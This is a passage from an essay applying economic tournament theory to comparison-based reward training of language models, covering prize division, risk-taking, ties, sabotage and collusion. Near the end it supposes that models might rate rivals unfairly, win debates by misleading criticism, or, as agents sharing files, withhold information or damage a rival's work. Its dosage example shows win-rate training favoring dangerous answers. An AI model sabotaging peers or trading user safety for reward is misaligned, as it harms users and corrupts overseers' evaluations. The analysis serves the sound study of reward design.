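Their formulas can be used to compare four ways of dividing a total prize of 1 among eight contestants whose cost of effort is e²/2. Gumbel luck, which gives the Bradley–Terry model, has a light tail, and Pareto luck has a heavy one. The last column applies the same formulas to training.

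| Division of the reward | Effort, Gumbel luck | Effort, Pareto luck | Signal in GRPO, Gumbel luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0.109 | 0.028 | 0.33 |
| One point per win in a random knockout | 0.078 | 0.066 | 0.52 |
| Evenly spaced by rank | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.76 |
| Equal for all but the last | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.65 |

With Gumbel luck, giving everything to the winner produces the most effort. The training column reverses this, because the firm has a fixed amount of money to divide, while GRPO rescales each group's rewards to the same standard deviation. The column shows the average advantage of a response that is slightly better than its seven rivals, per unit of extra quality. Winner-takes-all does worst because it ignores the order of the other seven responses, and evenly spaced rewards do best of the four. (A reward that goes only to the winner also favors erratic responses,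 which is the next section's subject.)

Zhang and colleagues chose evenly spaced rewards for ArenaRL, in line with this calculation. In Tournament-GRPO, changing the format also changes how the prizes are divided, so the study's comparison of formats compares prize divisions too. A knockout among eight reports gives three points to the winner, two to the other finalist, one to each losing semifinalist and none to the remaining four. When two of every four reports advance, the best two get the same score.

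The results for Tournament-GRPO only partly fit the calculation. A single knockout scored clearly lower than the round robin after the first pass (42.4 against 46.3) and slightly lower after the second (50.2 against 50.6). But most versions with repeated knockouts beat the round robin in the second pass, although in the calculation, averaging many random draws raises the knockout's signal only from 0.52 to about 0.60, still below the round robin's 0.76. The repeats may also average out the judge's errors, which the calculation leaves out, or the differences may be due to chance.

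The rank bonus for mathematics in *From Absolute to Relative* treats the top places almost equally and puts most of the difference lower down, although the paper describes it as a strong boost for the top-ranked responses. In a group of eight correct answers, first place receives 1.1000, second 1.0995, third 1.0931 and last 1.0000. This resembles the division of prizes that suits heavy-tailed luck.

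A direct test of the theory would have to keep the judge and the ranking the same and change only the reward for each rank. None of these studies does that, and none reports how heavy the tails are in its comparisons.

### Ties and strong groups

Cao and colleagues pair responses at random and ask the judge to compare each pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, they count the pair as a tie and leave both responses out of the update. This agrees with the model by Fleckinger and colleagues, in which settling ties with a coin toss was expensive. But more pairs should end in ties as the responses become more alike, so fewer of them contribute to training. The method produced more varied answers than GRPO, with about 30 percent more clusters per group, but it also includes a bonus for variety, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tie rule.

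Other methods handle ties differently. In ArenaRL's round robin, a tie counts as a win for neither response. In *GRRM*, Yang and colleagues trained the judge to declare a tie only where the reference ranking had one, so a tie means that two translations are equally good, whereas in Cao and colleagues' method it means that the judge contradicted itself.

Ranking can also penalize a good response because others in its group are better. With the rank bonus from *From Absolute to Relative*, half of the answers in a group of eight correct ones have a negative advantage, and the lowest-ranked has an advantage of −1.58. Without a correction, training would make these correct answers less likely. The method therefore keeps the advantage of every correct answer at or above −0.001 and that of every wrong answer at or below 0.001. The paper reports that this limit helps when the rank bonus is large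 enough to interfere with the reward for correctness.

Setting such a limit requires an answer key, which translation and most writing tasks lack. They also have the opposite problem, since the best response in a poor group earns a high reward. In *GRRM*, Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest combining the ranking with an absolute quality requirement.

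## Do tournaments reward risk-taking?

Risk here means the spread of a contestant's results around an unchanged average. The loser of a tournament gets the same prize whether they lose narrowly or badly, so a gamble that fails does the contestant little harm. Whether gambling also helps depends on how the contestant compares with the others and on how many of them win prizes.

### Two equal rivals

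If two workers have the same average output, and good and bad luck are equally likely, each wins half the time no matter how much risk either takes. But more risk makes near ties rarer, and effort in Lazear and Rosen's model depends on how often near ties occur.

Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, lets workers choose their risk as well as their effort, and finds a single equilibrium with too much risk and little effort. If the workers choose their risk first, each has a reason to choose a lot of it, because it makes effort less worthwhile for both. Take the standard example, with a prize spread of 3.54, an average prize of 1 and a cost of μ²/2 for effort μ:

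| Standard deviation of the two workers' luck | Effort by each worker | Expected payoff of each worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

When one worker doubles the risk, both workers put in less effort and each still wins half the time. If both double it, the firm pays each worker an average of 1 for an output of 0.5. Doubling the prize spread would restore effort only if the workers could not respond by taking still more risk.

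Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the worker with the "most moderate" output. Suppose, for example, that the prize goes to the worker whose output is closest to a target one unit above the two workers' average. A worker who doubles the standard deviation of their output then wins only 37 percent of the time, because very good and very bad results both miss the target. Effort still brings a worker closer to the target, and the incentive to exert it is 84 percent as strong as in the ordinary tournament. If the target were the workers' average output, extra effort would be as likely to overshoot as to help, and the incentive would disappear.

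Hvide suggests that the problem may help explain why executives' contracts contain so little relative pay, and that the remedy may explain workplace norms that favor mediocrity.

Laboratory tests support only part of this account. In *On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments* (Nieken, 2010), paired players each chose between a low-risk and a high-risk distribution of luck, saw the overall risk, and then chose their effort. Players did exert less effort when risk was high, but they did not learn to choose high risk. About half had still not settled on it after 27 rounds, according to *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016). Players also seemed to adjust their effort to their own choice of risk and ignore their opponent's, although both choices affect how often near ties occur.

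Overconfidence might be one reason people take less risk than the theory predicts. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) points out that if two equal players each believe they are the better one, both will see risk as a threat to their lead.

The workers in Hvide's model take risks because they foresee that effort will matter less afterwards. Selection alone would not produce this behavior in a language model. If an erratic style of answer wins half its comparisons against a steady one, training on win rates favors neither.

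### Ahead and behind

Now suppose one contestant's average is one unit below the rival's, and luck has a standard deviation of 1 for both. The weaker contestant wins 24 percent of the time, but would win 38 percent of the time after raising their own standard deviation to 3. The stronger contestant has the opposite incentive. Raising their own standard deviation to 3 would lower their chance of winning from 76 to 62 percent, while removing all luck from their own result would raise it to 84 percent.

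A leader has less reason to play safe when there are more rivals. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) models a two-period contest with a single prize. With two contestants, whoever leads after the first period takes no risk in the second, and the other takes as much as possible. With three or more, everyone takes maximum risk in the first period, and only the leader might stop doing so in the second, if the lead is large enough.

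For example, suppose a leader faces two rivals who both take the maximum risk, a standard deviation of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 34 percent of the time by taking no risk and 39 percent by taking as much as the rivals, because a small lead offers little protection when either rival could get lucky. With a lead of 1, taking no risk is better, and the leader wins 71 percent of the time instead of 63 percent.

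This reasoning doesn't apply directly to a group of responses sampled for the same prompt, because none of them can change in response to being behind. But a policy that trains against a stronger fixed opponent is behind in every comparison. If two styles have the same average quality, the more erratic one will win more often against that opponent, so selection should favor it. Selection should favor the steadier style once the policy overtakes the opponent.

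### Do fund managers gamble when they are behind?

Most of the evidence on leaders and trailers comes from mutual funds. Investors move money into funds that have recently done well but withdraw little from those that have done badly, and a fund usually earns a percentage of the money it manages. Managers' own pay may also depend on their rank. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article in strategy+business by Keith Brown and Laura Starks, gives the example of a bonus worth 100 percent of salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, 50 percent for the next quarter and nothing for the bottom half. A manager who is below the median in July has little to lose by taking more risk.

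Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, used data on 334 American growth funds to test whether funds that were behind at mid-year then took more risk. For each year, they divided the funds by whether their returns through mid-year were above or below the median, and by whether their volatility then rose by more or less than the median. If performance had no effect on risk, a quarter of the funds would be mid-year losers with an above-median rise in volatility. The actual share was 22.4 percent in 1980–1982 but 31.2 percent in 1989–1991. Brown and colleagues attributed the increase to the industry's growth and closer attention from investors.

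Later studies disagreed about whether the effect was real. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that it disappeared when he measured volatility from daily returns instead of monthly ones. Returns on successive days are correlated, which biases the monthly estimates.

Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001), in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*, identified a different problem. The standard statistical test treats each fund as independent evidence, but many funds hold similar shares, so their returns move together even after allowing for the market as a whole. Among 811 funds from 1976 to 1994, the standard test showed losers taking significantly more risk in five of the 19 years and significantly less in four. When they allowed for the correlation between funds, only one year remained significant at the 5 percent level, about what chance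 would produce.

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, then showed that sorting funds by mid-year returns also partly sorts them by first-half volatility. Unusually high or low volatility tends to return to normal, which can look like a deliberate change in risk. After correcting for this, Schwarz found that managers who were behind at mid-year did increase risk in the second half, which supports the original claim.

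Using daily data from 1999 to 2022, Chen and colleagues found that funds leading at the end of June cut their annualized volatility by 0.42 percentage points compared with funds in the middle. Funds with larger leads made larger cuts, as their theory predicts. But trailing funds also cut their volatility, by 0.34 points, although the theory predicts that they would take the maximum risk throughout. Chen and colleagues suggest that these managers feared being dismissed. If so, the simple model leaves out a penalty for finishing last.

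The evidence that leaders protect their position is therefore stronger than the evidence that those behind gamble. But it comes from funds, whose rewards only resemble those of a tournament because they also earn fees on the money they already hold.

### One prize for many contestants

In a contest with eight equal contestants and one prize, each wins 12.5 percent of the time. If one contestant doubles the standard deviation of their results without changing the average, their chance of winning rises to about 26 percent, because only an unusually good result can beat seven others, and such results are now more common. If all eight do the same, each contestant's chance returns to 12.5 percent and everyone's results are more erratic.

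The incentive reverses if everyone except the last of the eight gets a prize. Doubling the standard deviation then lowers a contestant's chance of a prize from 87.5 to 74 percent, because it makes finishing last more likely. Gaba and colleagues showed in 2004 that, when all winners get the same prize and contestants can choose only symmetric distributions, they take maximum risk if fewer than half of them win and no risk if more than half do.

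Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, replace this sudden switch with a gradual one by letting contestants choose any distribution of non-negative results with a given average. A contestant can, for example, combine many poor results with a few excellent ones. In equilibrium, results become more spread out when more contestants compete for the same prizes, or when the prizes become more unequal, measured by how much each exceeds the lowest prize.

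Fang and colleagues tested these predictions with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a distribution by placing 100 markers on the numbers from 0 to 50, and the markers' average value could be at most 9. The computer drew one marker from each student's distribution and ranked the results within each group. The table shows how widely students spread their markers under four of the prize schemes.

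| Prizes | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Four contestants: 370 for first, 10 for the rest | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Four contestants: 190, 130, 70 and 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Four contestants: 130 for all but the last, who gets 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Two contestants: 370 and 10 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The prizes in the four-contestant schemes add up to the same total, so the differences come from how the experimenters divided the money. Adding two people to the two-person contest, without adding another large prize, also raised the spread, from 6.2 to 9.2. Contrary to prediction, a contest with three large prizes for six people did not produce more spread than one with a single large prize for two.

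Making the prizes more equal can increase risk-taking in this model. If a firm moves 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one in a contest with prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the prizes become 1.75, 2, 3 and 3.25. Finishing last is then almost as good as finishing third, so contestants take more risk. Punishing only the last contestant reduces risk-taking, but extending the punishment to others near the bottom increases it again, because someone who is already likely to be punished has less reason to be careful.

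Andersson and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants, unlike the Wuhan students, could also exert effort. They divided 237 people in Copenhagen into groups of three and let them pay to raise their average result, the spread of their results, or both. The prizes always added up to 360 Danish crowns.

| Prizes | Predicted effort | Average effort | Predicted extra spread | Average extra spread |
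|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |

Splitting the prize money between the top two contestants lowered the spread of results by about 30 percent with almost no loss of effort. A single prize may produce the most effort when the distribution of luck has a light tail, but a firm that also wants reliable work may prefer to punish last place. People responded less to the prizes than the theory predicts, and they bought extra spread even when it should have hurt them. Those who invested most in effort also tended to invest most in spread, so a firm that dismissed its most erratic contestants might lose some of its hardest workers.

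Risk-taking may also depend on what contestants know about each other. *Peer information and risk taking under competitive and non competitive pay schemes* (Brown, Ryvkin and Brookins, 2017) found that people took significantly less risk under relative pay than under non-competitive pay when they had no information about their peers, but more when they could see what their peers had done or achieved.

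Selection can favor risk-taking without that information. If only the best of eight responses earns a reward, a rare style with twice the usual standard deviation earns it about twice as often as the others. Its share then roughly doubles in the first round of the selection rule used earlier. With evenly spaced rewards for each rank, the same style beats half its rivals on average, so it gains no advantage. The knockout in Tournament-GRPO falls between these two cases. A typical report among eight earns 0.875 points on average, while one with twice the usual standard deviation would earn about 1.11 if the judge made no errors.

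### When a disaster costs no more than a narrow defeat

Training on win rates can favor a style with a lower average score, as an earlier example showed, and the damage can be severe if the risk is lopsided. Suppose a medical chatbot can look up each dose, which produces an answer worth 1.0 on the Bradley–Terry scale. It can also state the dose from memory. That makes for a smoother answer, worth 1.1, in 96 percent of cases, and a dangerous one worth −100 in the other 4 percent. The average value of answering from memory is

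0.96 × 1.1 + 0.04 × (−100) = −2.9.

But its win rate against looking up the dose is

0.96 × σ(0.1) + 0.04 × σ(−101) = 0.504.

The dangerous answer can't lose more than one comparison, and the many slight wins outweigh it, so answering from memory becomes more common.

A more accurate judge makes this worse. Under the same selection rule, answering from memory would take about 500 rounds to grow from 10 to 85 percent of responses with the Bradley–Terry judge. With a judge who never makes a mistake, the smoother answer wins every time, the win rate is 96 percent, and the same change takes five rounds. The noisy judge does less harm because it often misses a difference of 0.1.

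A policy that maximized the scores of an accurate reward model would not answer from memory, because doing so has an average score of −2.9, compared with 1.0 for looking up the dose. The reward model would not need to score the dangerous answer precisely, since any score below −1.4 gives looking up the dose the higher average. This is fortunate, because a response that loses every comparison would produce the same comparisons whether it was worth −10 or −100.

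Even with an accurate reward model, training can favor the dangerous style if the algorithm changes the size of the rewards. Suppose GRPO uses the true scores on groups of eight responses, four in each style. In 85 percent of groups, no dangerous answer appears, and dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap of 0.1 into advantages of +1 for answering from memory and −1 for looking up. In a group with one dangerous answer, that answer gets −2.65 and the other seven get about +0.38 each. Over all groups, the average advantage is +0.79 for answering from memory and −0.79 for looking up. GRPO would therefore train the model to answer from memory, although subtracting only the group average would push it strongly toward looking up.

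These calculations assume that the policy cannot distinguish the wrong doses it remembers from the correct ones. If it can, training will discourage the dangerous answers and keep the smoother ones that are correct, whether the reward is a win rate or a score. The problem is therefore most serious for failures that the model cannot predict and that are too rare to appear in most groups.

### When only the best result matters

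Risk-taking can help a principal who needs only one good result. A firm that holds a design competition, for example, builds only the winning design, so the quality of the others doesn't matter. Nutz and Zhang (2022), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, study a model in which each contestant watches a private value rise and fall at random and decides when to stop, but is out if the value reaches zero. They prove that giving the whole reward to the winner always produces the best top result. If the principal cares about the average instead, the same scheme can work badly, because contestants who want only to finish first keep taking risks for too long when values tend to drift downward even slightly.

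The best scheme depends on which result the principal wants to improve. For example, Nutz and Zhang find that with ten contestants and no drift, rewarding the top seven equally produces the best fifth-place result.

Developers and users of language models are in the position of the firm with the design competition when they generate several answers and keep only the best. Researchers measure success at this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it equals

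1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the other half, while another has a 40 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 50 percent and the second solves 40 percent on average. With eight attempts, the first still solves 50 percent, but the second solves 98 percent.

Developers can train for this directly by making the reward depend on the best response in a group. With ordinary training for correctness, raising p by one percentage point adds the same expected reward on every problem. With pass@8 as the reward, raising p from 1 to 2 percent adds 7.2 percentage points, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent adds only 0.06. The policy therefore gains much more from occasionally solving a hard problem than from becoming reliable on one it already solves half the time. This is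 useful if an automatic check can identify the correct attempt, but not for a user who sees only one answer.

A similar trade-off exists for answers that vary in quality. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The best of eight answers from a policy with a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 therefore has an expected quality of 2.85, compared with 2.42 for a policy with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

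But a judge still has to identify the best answer. Landesberg's judge achieved only 21 percent of the possible improvement over a random choice. With a judge like that, the answer chosen from eight would be worth 0.60 on average from the erratic policy and 1.30 from the steady one. Training for the best of several samples therefore helps only if a much better judge, or an answer key, is available when people use the model.

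### Why training makes models less varied

Reinforcement learning usually makes a language model's responses less varied, the opposite of what one might expect if tournaments encouraged risk-taking. Cao and colleagues describe how a policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its output is, often falls rapidly as the policy concentrates on a few responses that were already likely. They consider this especially harmful in role-play, where a character should not give the same reply every time.

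Any reward that favors one response pushes a policy toward giving only that one, so tournament theory isn't needed to explain the loss of variety. Cao and colleagues describe this loss as a general problem in reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence against comparisons in particular. However, they warn that rewarding preference alone may also narrow a policy's responses.

Their variety bonus is meant to counter this. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, find the center of a small subgroup of responses, and reward those farthest from it. If all the responses in the subgroup are about equally far from the center, none gets the bonus. In experiments with models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, entropy fell more slowly than under GRPO. This shows that developers can partly offset the narrowing, but the researchers also changed the preference reward,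 so the bonus may not explain the whole difference.

Responses can become less varied without becoming safer. A policy that always states a dose from memory might write almost the same sentence each time, and its answers would be as risky as before. A measure such as entropy captures the variety between responses to one prompt, but not the risk in the quality of an answer.

The loss of variety can also slow training, because GRPO learns little from a group of similar responses. A common remedy is to sample each word more randomly, but in a long solution many small random changes can make the reasoning incoherent. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* that smaller models provide more useful variety because they follow different strategies consistently from start to finish.

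Their evidence comes from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Larger models in the Qwen3 family do better with a single attempt. But with 32 or more attempts, a model with 4 billion parameters overtakes one with 8 billion, and with about 200 attempts it can overtake one with 14 billion. This fits the prediction that variety matters more than the average when only the best attempt counts.

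Lucky guesses might explain part of the result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have an 18 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 200 attempts. With 32 attempts the chance is only 3 percent, so guessing is a weaker explanation for the smaller model's lead over the 8-billion-parameter one. The comparison is also between models of different sizes, so it doesn't show how training on preferences changes a single model.

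Xu and colleagues then used the smaller models' variety to train a larger one. Early in training, most of the solutions came from a fixed small model, and the larger model gradually took over. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model supplying the early solutions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.8 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME than with standard GRPO. Guessing is unlikely to explain this gain, because they also report improvements when the trained model gets only one attempt. The variety comes from a second model rather than from the reward, so developers can benefit from varied attempts without rewarding the policy for taking risks.

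## When do contestants sabotage each other or collude?

A contestant can also win by making a rival's result worse. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) used this possibility to defend a common view among personnel managers that keeping salaries close together reduces disharmony. He argued that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, smaller pay differences give them less reason to harm each other.

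Lazear defines sabotage as any costly action by one worker that lowers another's output, which includes quiet forms such as withholding help. The survey *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) gives the example of Microsoft, which once ranked its employees against one another. Some engineers reportedly withheld information from colleagues to stop them from moving up the rankings.

### One prize spread pays for effort and sabotage

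Suppose worker j's output is e_j − s_k plus luck, where e_j is j's effort and s_k is the sabotage by the rival, k. Apart from luck, j's lead is then

(e_j + s_j) − (e_k + s_k).

A unit of sabotage improves j's position in the ranking exactly as much as a unit of effort does, so the marginal reward for each is the prize spread times g(0).

For example, let effort cost e²/2 and sabotage cost s², let each unit of output be worth 1, and let g(0) be 1/4. With a prize spread of D, each worker chooses e = D/4 and s = D/8. The surplus per worker, which is the value of the output less both costs, is

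e − s − e²/2 − s² = D/8 − 3D²/64.

| Prize spread | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

If sabotage were impossible, a spread of 4 would be efficient and the surplus would be 0.5. With sabotage, the same spread destroys value, and the firm's best spread is 4/3. A piece rate of 1 per unit would still produce a surplus of 0.5, because a worker on piece rates gains nothing when a colleague's output falls. A tournament would be worth using here only if it had some other large advantage, such as protection from common noise.

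As the spread widens, output keeps rising but the workers' costs rise faster, so a firm that looked only at output could miss the problem.

Workers in this example supply two units of effort for every unit of sabotage whatever the prizes are, so narrowing the spread doesn't change the mix. To improve it, the firm has to make sabotage more costly, and Lazear suggested keeping the contestants apart. If separation multiplied the cost of sabotage by ten, the best spread would rise to 3.62 and the surplus to 0.43. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013), another overview, relates Lazear's example of the telephone company AT&T. Before its breakup, AT&T usually chose its president from its subsidiaries, apparently because rivals within the head office undermined one another more.

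### What people do when they can harm a rival

Saboteurs try not to leave evidence, so most of what economists know about sabotage comes from experiments. In Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), *Sabotage in Tournaments*, groups of four students played 30 rounds, with one as the employer and three as workers. The employer chose the total pay and how much more the winner would get than each of the two losers, from 0 to 192 points. Each worker then chose a level of effort, which raised their own output, and a level of sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals. Sabotage cost more per unit than effort.

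| Effect of widening the prize spread by 100 points | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +29.2 | +11.0 |
| Sabotage | +8.3 | +4.1 |
| Output | +12.5 | +3.0 |

Effort and sabotage both increased with the prize spread, as Lazear predicted, but by less than the theory implies. Because each worker had two saboteurs, the additional sabotage offset about three quarters of the additional effort. The employers chose the prizes, so groups with wide spreads may also have differed in other ways.

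Workers sabotaged each other even without prizes to compete for. Under neutral instructions, which asked them only to choose "numbers A and B", average sabotage was 11.0 in tournaments and 5.7 when all three workers received equal pay. When the instructions described a workplace and used the word "sabotage", the overall average fell from 9.5 to 7.1.

At a given spread, higher total pay raised effort by about 9 points, contrary to the basic model, but did not change sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that workers rewarded a generous employer with more effort rather than less sabotage because more effort also improved their own chance of winning, while less sabotage would have reduced it.

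In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) studied unfair ratings, a subtler kind of sabotage. They had 160 students spend 30 minutes preparing letters and addressing envelopes by hand, in sessions of eight. Everyone earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in the tournaments the best performer also received $25. The students counted and rated one another's envelopes, but in one of the two tournaments only a supervisor's assessment affected pay. A postal worker later assessed all the envelopes independently.

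| Scheme | Average output, according to the postal worker | Average output, according to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, only the supervisor's rating counts | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, peers' ratings count | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The students rated each other slightly generously under the piece rate and harshly in both tournaments, even the one where ratings did not affect pay. When ratings did affect pay, they credited each other with two fewer envelopes than the postal worker did. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing.

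The larger loss was in real output, which was 2.7 envelopes lower when peers' ratings counted than when they did not. Only 60 percent of the students in the tournament with peer ratings said they had expected an accurate count, and once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for these expectations, the drop in output relative to the piece rate disappeared. This suggests that students worked less because they expected unfair ratings. But they reported their expectations at the end of the session, so some may have been explaining a poor performance.

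Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, found much the same among professional vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. The packers competed in groups of three to pack tomatoes. The researchers divided 1,400 rupees among each group, either fairly evenly (600, 400 and 400) or unevenly (1,000, 200 and 200). Performance below is an expert's count of the tomatoes packed multiplied by the expert's quality rating.

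| Who determined the winner | Performance, flatter prizes | Performance, steeper prizes | Workers who then chose the steeper prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 73.3 | 87.1 | 100% |
| The other two workers | 72.3 | 74.2 | 9% |

Steeper prizes clearly improved performance only when the expert judged the work. When the workers judged each other, they underrated quality by an average of 5.7 points out of 100 under the flatter prizes and 20.5 points under the steeper ones. Across all the peer-judged contests, these ratings changed the ranking in roughly 30 to 40 percent of groups. Workers whose peers had been especially harsh under the steeper prizes were more likely to choose the flatter ones afterwards.

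The last column is evidence against one explanation for equal pay, that workers simply dislike competition or inequality. Every worker chose the steeper prizes when an expert judged. When peers judged, workers tended to avoid the steeper prizes even in a further test where those prizes totaled 1,750 rupees per group and the flatter ones totaled 1,050.

Professional football offers some evidence from outside experiments. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared matches before and after the Spanish league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. As a control, they used another competition between the same teams in which the rewards had not changed. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. Carpenter and colleagues report no net change in scoring. The increase in fouls is a better measure of sabotage than the increase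 in defenders, because defending is a legitimate part of football.

### Why the best contestants are the usual targets

With three or more contestants, a saboteur must choose whom to harm. Suppose A's average output is one unit higher than B's and C's, and luck follows the Gumbel distribution behind the Bradley–Terry model. A wins 58 percent of the time, and B and C win 21 percent each. If B can lower one rival's output by half a unit, targeting A raises B's chance of winning to 27 percent, while targeting C raises it only to 23 percent. C has the same incentive. If both target A, all three contestants win equally often, and the result no longer indicates who is best.

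Talented people may stay out of a contest where rivals can sabotage them, or avoid taking an early lead. In laboratory contests that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, people who led before the final round suffered more sabotage, and contestants tried less hard in earlier rounds because they expected it. Hiding the interim standings helped, because saboteurs then didn't know whom to target.

Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter looked for the same pattern in 1,422 fights at judo world championships. Judo penalizes certain moves that only hinder the opponent's attack. In 2009 a rule change let each fighter commit one such offense without a penalty, and fighters then committed more of them. Lower-ranked fighters used these moves more often, as did fighters facing higher-ranked opponents. This may not be deliberate targeting, though, because a fighter who meets a strong attacker also has more attacks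 to stop.

Adding contestants makes it less worthwhile to sabotage any one of them. With two equal contestants, one's chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 percent whether one raises one's own output by half a unit or lowers the rival's by the same amount. With eight, raising one's own output by half a unit increases the chance from 12.5 to 19.1 percent, but lowering one rival's increases it only to 13.1 percent, because the six other rivals benefit too. This difference disappears if a single act harms every rival. In an earlier experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch where sabotage worked that way, the number of contestants did not affect the amount of sabotage.

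Handicaps can increase sabotage by making a contest closer, since sabotage, like effort, is most worthwhile when the contest is close. Amegashie reports that Brown and Chowdhury studied 9,646 British horse races and found that jockeys were substantially more likely to interfere with other horses when the better horses carried extra weight.

### Agreeing to work less

Collusion also exploits the fact that only relative results count, but it benefits all the contestants at the firm's expense. Take the Bradley–Terry example without sabotage, with prizes of 3 and −1, and suppose each worker can choose only an effort of 1, at a cost of 0.5, or no effort. These are one worker's expected payoffs:

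| | Rival works | Rival does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Worker works | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| Worker does nothing | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Fleckinger and colleagues show that relative pay generally creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each worker does better by working whatever the rival does, yet both would be better off if neither worked. In a single contest, this protects the firm from collusion because neither worker can trust the other to do nothing.

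If the same workers meet every month, they can enforce an agreement by threatening to go back to working hard. A worker who breaks the agreement gains 0.42 once and loses 0.50 in every later month. The agreement holds if next month's payoff matters to each worker at least 46 percent as much as this month's. The workers must also see each other's effort, because one of them wins every month anyway and the ranking alone would not reveal cheating.

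Preventing collusion can be expensive. Suppose effort raises each worker's chance of success from 30 to 60 percent, and the firm pays a bonus for succeeding while the other fails. If the results are independent, each worker earns the bonus 24 percent of the time when both work and 21 percent of the time when neither does, so they lose little by agreeing not to work. Formulas from Fleckinger and colleagues imply that if the workers can make binding side deals, the bonus has to be four times as large to keep them working. A bonus for succeeding together avoids this problem because each worker then wants the other to work.

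The best-known field evidence comes from a British fruit farm. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004), in *Relative and Absolute Incentives*, analyzed the records of 142 pickers during the 2002 season. For the first half of the season, a picker's daily pay was

hours worked × target hourly wage × (own productivity / average productivity in the field).

The managers used this formula because it removed the effects of weather and field conditions, which are common noise. The formula isn't a tournament, since someone who picked 20 percent more than average earned 20 percent more than the target wage. But if everyone in the field had picked half as much fruit, everyone would have earned the same as before.

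The managers thought productivity was too low, and halfway through the season they switched to a piece rate without warning. The average worker's productivity rose by at least 50 percent, with no loss of quality.

Selfish workers would have behaved almost identically under the two schemes. One person's effort barely changes the average, so in a field of 40 identical workers, the model used by Bandiera and colleagues predicts only 1.3 percent less effort under relative pay. Workers who cared as much about each colleague's earnings as about their own would have done as little as possible. The actual workers fell between these extremes. In the simplest version of the model, with identical workers in a large group,

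effort under relative pay = √(1 − π) × effort under the piece rate,

where π is the weight a worker puts on each colleague's benefit compared with their own. A 50 percent increase after the switch implies a π of about 0.56. The researchers' own estimate, which allows for differences in ability, is about one half.

Under relative pay, but not under the piece rate, people also worked less hard when more of their friends were in the field, especially in small groups. The published version of the study, *Social preferences and the response to incentives* (2005), reports that workers held back only when they could monitor each other. This suggests collusion rather than pure kindness, which would have led them to hold back even when nobody could see.

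Piece rates always came later in the season, so another change over the summer could explain part of the increase. The researchers controlled for many such factors, and a seasonal change would not explain why friends mattered only under relative pay. Harbring and Irlenbusch, by contrast, saw no sign of collusion among their student workers, even when the students could chat, perhaps because the employer could read every message.

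### Can one response sabotage another?

When developers sample several responses to the same prompt, the model normally writes each one without access to the others. This is an extreme form of the separation Lazear recommends for contestants, and it rules out direct sabotage. A response could still affect how a judge sees the others if the judge reads several together.

The students and the packers sabotaged each other through their ratings, but a model that judges its own work does not necessarily have a reason to do the same. In the study of moral arguments by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, for example, one model wrote all eight arguments and compared them. Training rewarded the arguments and not the verdicts, so the model gained nothing by treating any argument unfairly. Models would be closer to the packers' position if several different ones graded each other's work and earned a reward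 for coming first. The experiment in West Bengal suggests using a judge with no stake in the result.

Models in a debate can also affect each other, since each reads and answers the other's arguments. Attacking a rival's case is part of the task and can be useful. Chowdhury and Gürtler make this point about politics, where exposing an opponent's lie lowers the opponent's chances but informs voters. A debater earns the same reward for winning by exposing a real error as by making a sound argument look wrong, much as one prize spread rewards both effort and sabotage. Whether training favors accurate or misleading criticism depends on how well the judge can tell them apart.

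Models are most like Lazear's workers when they share a workspace. Agents that edit the same files or depend on each other's notes could withhold information or damage a rival's work. They would not have to plan this, because if agents that happened to leave out useful details won more often, training would make the omission more common.

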